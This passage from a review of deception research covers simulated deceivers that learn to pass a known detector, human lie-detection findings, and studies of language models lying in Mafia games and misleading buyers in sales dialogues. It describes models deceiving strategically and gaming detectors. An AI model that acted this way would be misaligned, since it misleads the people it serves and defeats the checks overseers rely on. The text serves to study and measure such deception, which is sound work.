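But copying an honest speaker can create other risks. To match a real victim's story, the celebrity would have to deny that the fan was new to the club, which the club's staff might know is a lie. If she leaves the detail alone, her story looks slightly odd. A listener that both examines her reasoning and talks to the staff is therefore harder to deceive than one that does only one or the other.

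### Noticing deception without understanding it

The methods described so far need some idea of how a deceiver thinks. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study a listener that can't represent the deceiver's reasoning at all. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that chooses actions while uncertain about other agents' goals and beliefs.

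Agents in this model reason at different depths. A level −1 agent doesn't model other agents' minds. A level 0 agent assumes that others are at level −1, and a level 1 agent assumes that others are at level 0. A level 0 listener therefore can't consider that a level 1 speaker might be manipulating it. It picks the best explanation it has, even if all of its explanations are wrong.

In the first game, the speaker receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the listener a share. If the listener accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything. The offers are the speaker's only messages, and the listener knows of three types of speaker:

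- a random speaker, which is equally likely to offer any share
- a speaker that gains only if it keeps more than a tenth of the money
- a speaker that gains only if it keeps more than half

The listener refuses low offers from the last two types because refusing makes them offer more, but it accepts any offer from a random speaker because refusing wouldn't change the next one.

A level 1 speaker takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested level −1 speaker would be very unlikely to make. Once the listener decides the speaker is random, the speaker cuts its offers sharply. The listener isn't alarmed, because a random speaker is as likely to produce a long run of low offers as any other particular sequence. On average, the deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the listener expects, depending on the deceiver's threshold.

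Alon and colleagues add a detector with two tests. The listener simulates 200 games with each type of speaker that it knows about, then compares them with the real game:

- **Pattern of offers:** It compresses each sequence of offers with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a run of identical low offers looks wrong for a random speaker.
- **Total reward:** It checks whether its winnings so far are within the range that it would expect from that type.

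If a type fails either test, the listener rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the listener has ruled out every type, it concludes that the speaker is something it can't model and refuses all further offers, which costs both of them money. But the deceiver can simulate the listener, so it knows this will happen and has a reason to avoid it.

The deceiver still pretends to be random, but it now has to vary its offers and give the listener a more believable total. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the speaker's winnings to the listener's fell by more than 40%. The listener's own average winnings per round depended heavily on the speaker and on how strict the tests were:

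| Speaker | Listener's winnings without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver with the low threshold | About 0.1 | About 0.2 at the best settings |
| Deceiver with the high threshold | About 0.1 | Below 0.1, except at the loosest settings |
| Genuinely random speaker | About 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, and less at stricter ones |

The smaller gap is therefore not always good news for the listener. Against the high-threshold deceiver, both sides usually end up with less.

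False alarms are also a serious problem. The listener wrongly rejects a genuinely random speaker in somewhat under half of games at the loosest settings and in almost all games at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the detector overly aggressive. No single setting worked best against all three speakers.

### When the deceiver is deceived

The second game has two payoff tables, and chance picks one for all 12 rounds. The speaker may know which table is in use, but the listener doesn't. In each round the speaker chooses a row while the listener chooses a column, and whatever the speaker wins the listener loses. They see each other's moves but not the payoffs until the end. The speaker's winnings are:

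| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose they are using table 1. A simple speaker plays the top row, which yields more points on average. The listener infers that they are using table 1 and chooses the middle column, so neither wins anything. A level 1 speaker starts with the bottom row, as if they were using table 2. The listener then chooses the left column, which would be safe in table 2 but loses it 4 points here.

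A level 2 listener recognizes the trick and chooses the right column, so a speaker that keeps playing the bottom row loses 2 points each time. A level 1 speaker can't represent a listener that understands its plan, so it attributes the listener's strange choices to chance.

In this case, Alon and colleagues give the detector to the speaker. The speaker can't compare rewards because they stay hidden, but it notices that the listener's choices don't fit any listener it knows about. The detector then protects the speaker by making it switch to the row with the best worst case. In table 1 that is the top row, which an honest speaker would also play, so the speaker gives up its own deception. The listener moves to the middle column and both get nothing.

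### What if the deceiver knows the detector?

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. In the money-sharing game, the low-threshold deceiver uses this knowledge to make offers that pass for as long as such offers are profitable. When they would have to be too generous to be profitable, it makes an offer that fails, and the game effectively ends. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

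The deceiver therefore behaves as the argument at the start of this section predicts, and passing the detector still doesn't show that it is honest. But to pass, it has to treat the listener more as a random speaker would, so it has less to gain. The detector can thus limit the harm from a deceiver it fails to identify. A check on the words alone wouldn't do this if the deceiver could pass it without giving anything up.

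This protection depends on the listener having an accurate model of honest behavior. In the simulations, the listener has a complete list of the ordinary speakers and how each behaves. If the list misdescribed or omitted an honest speaker, the listener could punish that speaker by mistake. Abnormal behavior is also harder to detect if honest speakers behave erratically. Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar detector to the outputs of language models, but their experiments involve only simulated players in these two games.

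The listener also needs time to notice and respond. In the money-sharing game, it sees its winnings after every round and can refuse the next offer. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deceiver might be generous until the last moment and then betray the listener. The dealer selling the van with the cracked engine has to deceive the buyer only once, and the buyer wouldn't notice that the van was worth less than expected until it broke down.

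## What do experiments with people and language models show about such checks?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged messages without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%.

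The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies. They tended to judge messages true whether or not they were, which is called a truth bias.

Suppose a listener thinks that 20% of speakers are deceivers, as in the last section, and asks a typical judge whether a particular speaker is lying. The chance that the speaker is a deceiver falls to 17.6% if the judge says no and rises to 23.5% if the judge says yes, so neither answer should change what the listener does.

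Most of these judges watched recordings with sound, and Bond and colleagues' experiment on incentives suggested that watching a speaker can distract people from better evidence. But reading the words alone doesn't clearly help. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people judged real and invented accounts of bad experiences. Each person read transcripts, heard audio or watched video, and the format made no detectable difference. All three groups did better on truths than on lies.

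### Do liars contradict themselves?

In the same study, 76% of participants thought liars contradict themselves more than honest speakers do. Bogaard and colleagues count this among the few popular beliefs about lying that earlier research supports. But *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of studies in which interviewers questioned people several times, and the liars were at least as consistent as the honest speakers.

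These findings may not conflict, because they involve different comparisons. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* distinguishes consistency within one statement, between one person's statements, and between members of a group. Liars who improvise may contradict themselves within a single statement. Liars who have prepared a story can repeat it at every interview, while honest speakers try to remember the event each time and get some details wrong. Masip and colleagues call this the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis.

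It also matters what kind of inconsistency the listener finds. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* summarises an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, who had people recall the same event twice:

| Detail | How often it was accurate |
|---|---|
| In both accounts | 95% |
| Only in the first account | 93% |
| Only in the second account | 87% |
| Contradicted between the accounts | 49% |

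Contradictions were rare. A coherence check that treated every added or missing detail as suspicious would therefore flag a lot of accurate testimony.

Masip and colleagues designed an interview to make it harder for liars to repeat themselves. Innocent participants carried out harmless tasks, while guilty participants committed a mock crime and then had to pretend they had done the tasks instead. Before the interview, the guilty participants could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks. The researchers expected them to ask about the main events and neglect incidental details.

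The interviewer asked only about the alibi, including small details such as the colour of an office door, and told participants to answer quickly. A week later, the interviewer unexpectedly asked the same questions again. The liars gave less accurate, less consistent and more evasive answers than the innocent participants:

| Basis for the classification | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| The interviewer's own judgement | 54% |
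| Consistency between the two interviews | About 70% |
| Evasive answers, such as "I don't know" | About 85% |
| Consistency, taking evasive answers into account | Over 90% |
| Accuracy of the answers | Over 90% |

A coherence check can therefore work quite well on people if the interviewer sets it up carefully. However, the liars had little time to prepare and no warning of the second interview. Someone who had done the same tasks on another day could have remembered the door. The accuracy score also requires the interviewer to know the right answers, so it tests the alibi against both outside facts and the suspect's own statements.

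Listeners react to apparent inconsistency even without such a procedure. In *The source of the truth bias* (Street and Masip, 2015), 83 students watched speakers answer three questions and judged their honesty after each answer. The share of "truth" judgements fell from 61% after the first answer to 54% after the third. It also fell when the researchers played the answers in reverse order, so the speakers were probably not becoming less convincing as they went on.

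By the third answer, the students had become more suspicious but no better at separating lies from truths. They caught more lies but also wrongly rejected more truths. Street and Masip found, across three sets of judges, that people moved further towards "lie" when a speaker's answers seemed inconsistent. They also cite earlier work in which people saw inconsistencies that weren't there.

### Is belief a default or a good guess?

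Researchers disagree about why people believe so many lies. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people don't consider whether a speaker is lying until something, such as an apparent contradiction, makes them suspicious. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* points out that, under this theory, people who haven't been prompted to think about deception should catch almost no lies as they hear them.

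If this is right, the 48% figure overstates how vigilant people are, because an experimenter who asks whether a statement is a lie gives them a reason to doubt it. The buyer of the van had no such prompt.

*ALIED* (Street, 2015) gives a different explanation, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people combine evidence about the particular statement with general knowledge, such as how often salespeople lie. They rely more on general knowledge when the evidence about the statement is weak. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, "true" is usually a sensible guess.

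The two accounts differ over listeners who expect lies. Street points out that police officers tend to judge speakers dishonest, and that when the situation favours disbelief, people can judge a statement to be a lie as quickly and easily as they judge one to be true. This is hard to explain if disbelief always takes effort to override a default. Levine could treat the officers' expectations as a trigger, but Street objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that made a person suspicious could count as one.

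Bridewell and Isaac's third physician, who trusts her patient until she notices a contradiction, behaves much as Levine would expect. The buyer of the flat, who starts from an estimate of how many sellers would lie, is closer to Street's account. Levine and Street (2024) later compared the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*.

They agree that behavior is a poor guide to whether someone is lying. Street reads *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) as showing that people mostly use the better cues available to them, but that even those cues are weak. Teaching people to spot cues can therefore raise their accuracy only a little.

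Facts about the situation can help much more. Street describes an experiment by Blair, Levine and Shaw in which people detected lies about a crime better when they knew where it happened and what the thief stole. People can detect lies almost perfectly when they know the speaker's incentives, as Bond and colleagues showed with the bored students and the clock.

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) recommends that interviewers investigate before they ask questions, ignore how confident or friendly the speaker seems, and check any details they can. Levine has a personal reason to distrust visual detail, a common cue to honesty. He has no visual memory and can't honestly describe something he saw in visual detail, so a judge who expected such detail from honest witnesses might think he was lying.

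Levine also argues that a message's plausibility depends on who hears it, so the same message can pass one listener's plausibility check and fail another's. Suppose somebody reports an experiment in which people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Most listeners would conclude only that people are bad at detecting lies. Levine knows that the result is three standard deviations below the average in Bond and DePaulo's review, and that few known mechanisms could produce it, so he would look at the experiment more closely.

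### When an unlikely truth costs the speaker trust

A listener can also use a message to judge its source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, examine two mathematical models of this. In the simpler one, by Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source in effect flips a coin. Let r be the listener's initial belief that the source is reliable, and p its initial belief in the claim. After the source makes the claim:

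P(reliable | claim) = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × 0.5)

The source gains trust if the listener already thought the claim more likely than not, and loses trust otherwise.

Here are some invented numbers for two dealers that the buyer initially considers 80% likely to be reliable. One honestly reports that a ten-year-old van has done only 9,000 miles, which the buyer thought 10% likely. The other lies and reports a mileage in a range the buyer thought 90% likely. Each dealer then says that the engine is sound, and the buyer begins with no view about that:

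| | Honest dealer with surprising news | Liar with an ordinary story |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the dealer is reliable, after the mileage claim | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Belief in the mileage claim | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Belief that the engine is sound, after the second claim | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The honest dealer loses trust by telling the truth, and the buyer also becomes less likely to believe a claim unrelated to mileage. The buyer is still being rational. If unreliable dealers reported mileages at random, surprising claims would come more often from them than from reliable dealers, and this rule would serve the buyer well over many purchases.

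But a deceiver doesn't choose its claims at random. Suppose an unreliable dealer would tell the ordinary story 95% of the time and make the surprising claim only 2% of the time, because it knows that buyers check plausibility. Using these figures instead of 0.5 reverses the result. The ordinary story now lowers the buyer's trust from 80% to 79%, while the surprising claim raises it to 95%. As with Pilditch and colleagues' corrupt inspectors, the listener needs to know what a deceiver would say.

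Collins and colleagues tested whether people adjust their trust in this way. Participants rated a source from 0 to 10 before and after seeing it make a claim. In one example, a man called Michael recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. The experiment described him as a clinical nurse specialist to some participants and as a drug addict to others.

In the first experiment on trust, with 131 people, an expected claim raised the source's rating by 0.45 points on average and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, the rise was similar, at 0.51, but the drop was only 0.20, which was too small and uncertain to tell whether the effect was real.

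A third experiment, with 416 participants, did not mention reliability. Most participants first saw a source make either an expected or an unexpected claim, then read a neutral claim from the same source about something else, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. The rest read only the neutral claim. Participants who had seen the expected claim found the neutral one more convincing than those who had seen the unexpected claim, which supports the carry-over in the example of the two dealers. However, neither group differed reliably from those who had seen no earlier claim, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from lost trust.

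In two experiments on belief, people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source, by 0.72 points in one and 1.73 in the other. The coin-flip model does not allow for this drop. Collins and colleagues think it fits a second model, by Olsson and Angere, in which a listener can take a source's claim as evidence that the opposite is true. Sarkadi's sceptical listener followed an extreme version of that rule.

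### Language models in a game of lies

The early deceptive programs could plan a remark but couldn't hold an open-ended conversation. Language models can, and researchers often test their ability to deceive with social deduction games, in which a few players hide their roles from the rest. In Mafia (also called Werewolf), the mafia secretly eliminate a player each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes somebody out.

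Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games with ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of them mafia. The players could speak whenever they chose instead of taking turns. The researchers then removed the players' roles from the transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia. They did the same with 28 games between people. The detector named at least one of the mafia correctly this often:

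| Transcript given to the detector | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 only | 31% | 46% |
| Up to day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Up to day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Up to day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector identified both mafia in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, and say that this holds on every day of the game. But on day 4 the detector did better on the GPT-4o games. Only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long, so the reversal may be due to chance. The overall difference of about six points could also be due to chance, especially because the total counts each game once for every day it lasted.

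The transcripts also differ in ways that have little to do with deception, such as length. An average GPT-4o game ran to about 29,500 words, and an average human game to about 430. The detector may have been worse at finding the evidence in the longer transcripts, or the honest copies of GPT-4o may have sounded as suspicious as the mafia. In the human games, a few words might have revealed a mafia member.

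One of the detector's mistakes shows how hard it is to infer motives from such conversations. It flagged Elliot, an honest player, partly because he kept accusing particular people, which it treated as an attempt to manipulate the vote. But honest players have to accuse people to win, and one of the players Elliot accused and voted against, River, was in the mafia.

Kao and colleagues count everything the mafia say as a lie, although a mafia player can say many true things. *WOLF* (2025), a study built around Werewolf, reports a related problem with earlier work on these games, which usually recorded who won or was eliminated but not which statements were lies or whether anyone caught them. Those records cannot show whether a deceiver won because it lied well, because it voted well, or because everyone else was careless.

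Even so, the studies that *WOLF* summarises mostly found models better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In *The Traitors*, models lied but were easily fooled by other models. GPT-4 impostors in *Hoodwinked* lied convincingly, while the models trying to identify them did poorly. *OpenDeception* found that models often planned to deceive but rarely recognised the same intention in others.

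Models that judge statements from outside a game are also biased towards judging them true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had less of this truth bias than other models but more than people. Several advanced models of the time, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and R1 from DeepSeek, did well on truths but poorly on lies. A listener built from one of these models would usually believe both honest speakers and fluent liars.

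All these models are now several generations old. More capable models might be better at both detecting lies and telling them, and the results don't show which ability grows faster.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Instead of asking who got caught, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. They call this belief misalignment. The listener's error is the total difference between its beliefs and the facts, where each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a conversation in which the speaker sends n messages:

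misalignment = (error afterwards − error beforehand) / n

This looks close to the early planning models, but it compares the listener's beliefs with the world, whereas the early definitions compare them with what the speaker believes and wants. Suppose the van's engine is cracked, so the fact "the engine is sound" has the value 0. With one message from the dealer and some invented beliefs for the buyer, the measure gives these scores:

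| Case | Buyer's belief that the engine is sound | Misalignment | Deception by the early definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer lies and the buyer believes it | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | Yes |
| The dealer is honestly mistaken | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | No |
| The dealer mentions the March inspection | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.3 | Yes |
| The dealer lies and the buyer ignores it | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | Yes, an attempt |
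| The dealer says nothing about the engine, which the buyer already thinks is sound | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 | Yes, by concealment |

The measure handles misleading truths well, because the score doesn't depend on whether the words were false. It can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, since the formula includes nothing about the speaker's mind. It also misses concealment that only leaves a false belief in place. Sartre's prisoner would get a negative score for his lie about the cemetery, because the lie happened to lead the interrogators to the truth.

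Adding up errors over several facts can also hide a serious lie. Suppose the buyer also wonders whether the van has a full service history and a new clutch, and both are true. The buyer starts at 0.5 on all three facts, for a total error of 1.5. The dealer tells the truth about the history and the clutch, lies about the engine, and raises the buyer's belief in each claim to 0.9. The total error is now 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the misalignment is about −0.13. By this measure, the dealer has informed the buyer, even though the buyer is about to pay for a van with a cracked engine.

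Abdulhai and colleagues tried the measure on four tasks. A seller persuades a buyer to see a house, a nutritionist encourages a patient to live healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over a set of items. One language model plays the speaker, and another plays a listener not instructed to be suspicious. Further calls to language models estimate the listener's beliefs and score the speaker's messages.

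Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements and 0.67 for asking a model whether each message was deceptive. A measure of how much the listener changed its mind in either direction, towards the truth or away from it, reached 0.74. With so few conversations, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 isn't strong evidence that comparing beliefs with the truth improves the match with human ratings.

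Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in 26% of their messages without being instructed to, and that models trained with human feedback deceive at a rate of 43%. The 26% figure matches the average share of messages that a model judged deceptive. The 43% figure seems to be an average misalignment score, which measures a distance rather than a share of messages, so comparing the two figures can't show that training increased deception.

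### Told to lie, trying to win, or simply wrong?

A language model can make a false statement for several reasons. The mafia in Kao and colleagues' games lied because the rules gave them a role that requires deception. Abdulhai and colleagues explicitly told some speakers to deceive, which made them consistently more misleading in the bargaining task. Such tests show what a model can do when it is asked to deceive.

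Their default condition is closer to the example of the dealer with the van. It gives the speaker a motive but doesn't mention deception. In the house task, the model receives a list of the house's true features and the goal of convincing the buyer to visit. In one exchange, the seller calls a small house "quite spacious".

The seller had the correct information, so ignorance doesn't explain this. It might have been pursuing the visit, or it might have produced a typical estate agent's phrase without using the list at all. One way to tell these apart is to see whether the falsehoods follow the goal. Abdulhai and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Higher scores mean more misalignment, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1:

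| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before tuning | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 8B, after tuning | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 70B, before tuning | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 70B, after tuning | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Tuning lowered both models' scores for nutrition and charity and raised them for the house. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as a sign that models deceive strategically when it helps them succeed. That explanation fits the house results but not the bargaining results, where neither model became more misleading. Tuning may also have made the models better at playing a salesperson in general, which includes exaggerating.

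A model can also be wrong without lying. If nobody had told the seller how big the house was, "quite spacious" could be a guess, and it might be bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. To call it a lie, a listener would need evidence that the model represented the house as small. According to *WOLF*'s summary of another study, *MASK*, models often represent the truth internally even when their answers are dishonest, which suggests that such evidence can exist.

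Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They trained the 8B model to keep its score low in the house task, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned version. Its average success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, although the results varied widely. Asking for honesty was less dependable, as a 70B model told to be truthful still scored 0.75. But training on this measure only teaches a speaker to leave the listener with fairly accurate beliefs about the listed features, so the speaker could still conceal a fault that isn't on the list.

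### Would follow-up questions expose a model?

Masip and colleagues' interview suggests when the last section's methods of cross-examining a model might work. The liars in their study had to invent small details quickly and remember them for a week. A language model that still has the whole conversation in its context doesn't need to remember its earlier answers in this way.

An interviewer could take that advantage away by questioning two copies of the model without letting either see the other's answers. If the copies had to make up the colour of the office door, they might choose different colours. The disagreement would be good evidence that at least one was inventing its answer, but it wouldn't show why, because an honest model that guesses when it doesn't know could produce the same result.

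The copies would also agree whenever they had the same false story to work from. The seller's instructions could specify the colour of every door in an imaginary house, or the two copies could share a mistake from their training. If the model is only concealing something, it can give true answers to every question about other subjects. A buyer who asks both copies about the van's mileage, doors and service history will get matching answers but learn nothing about the engine.
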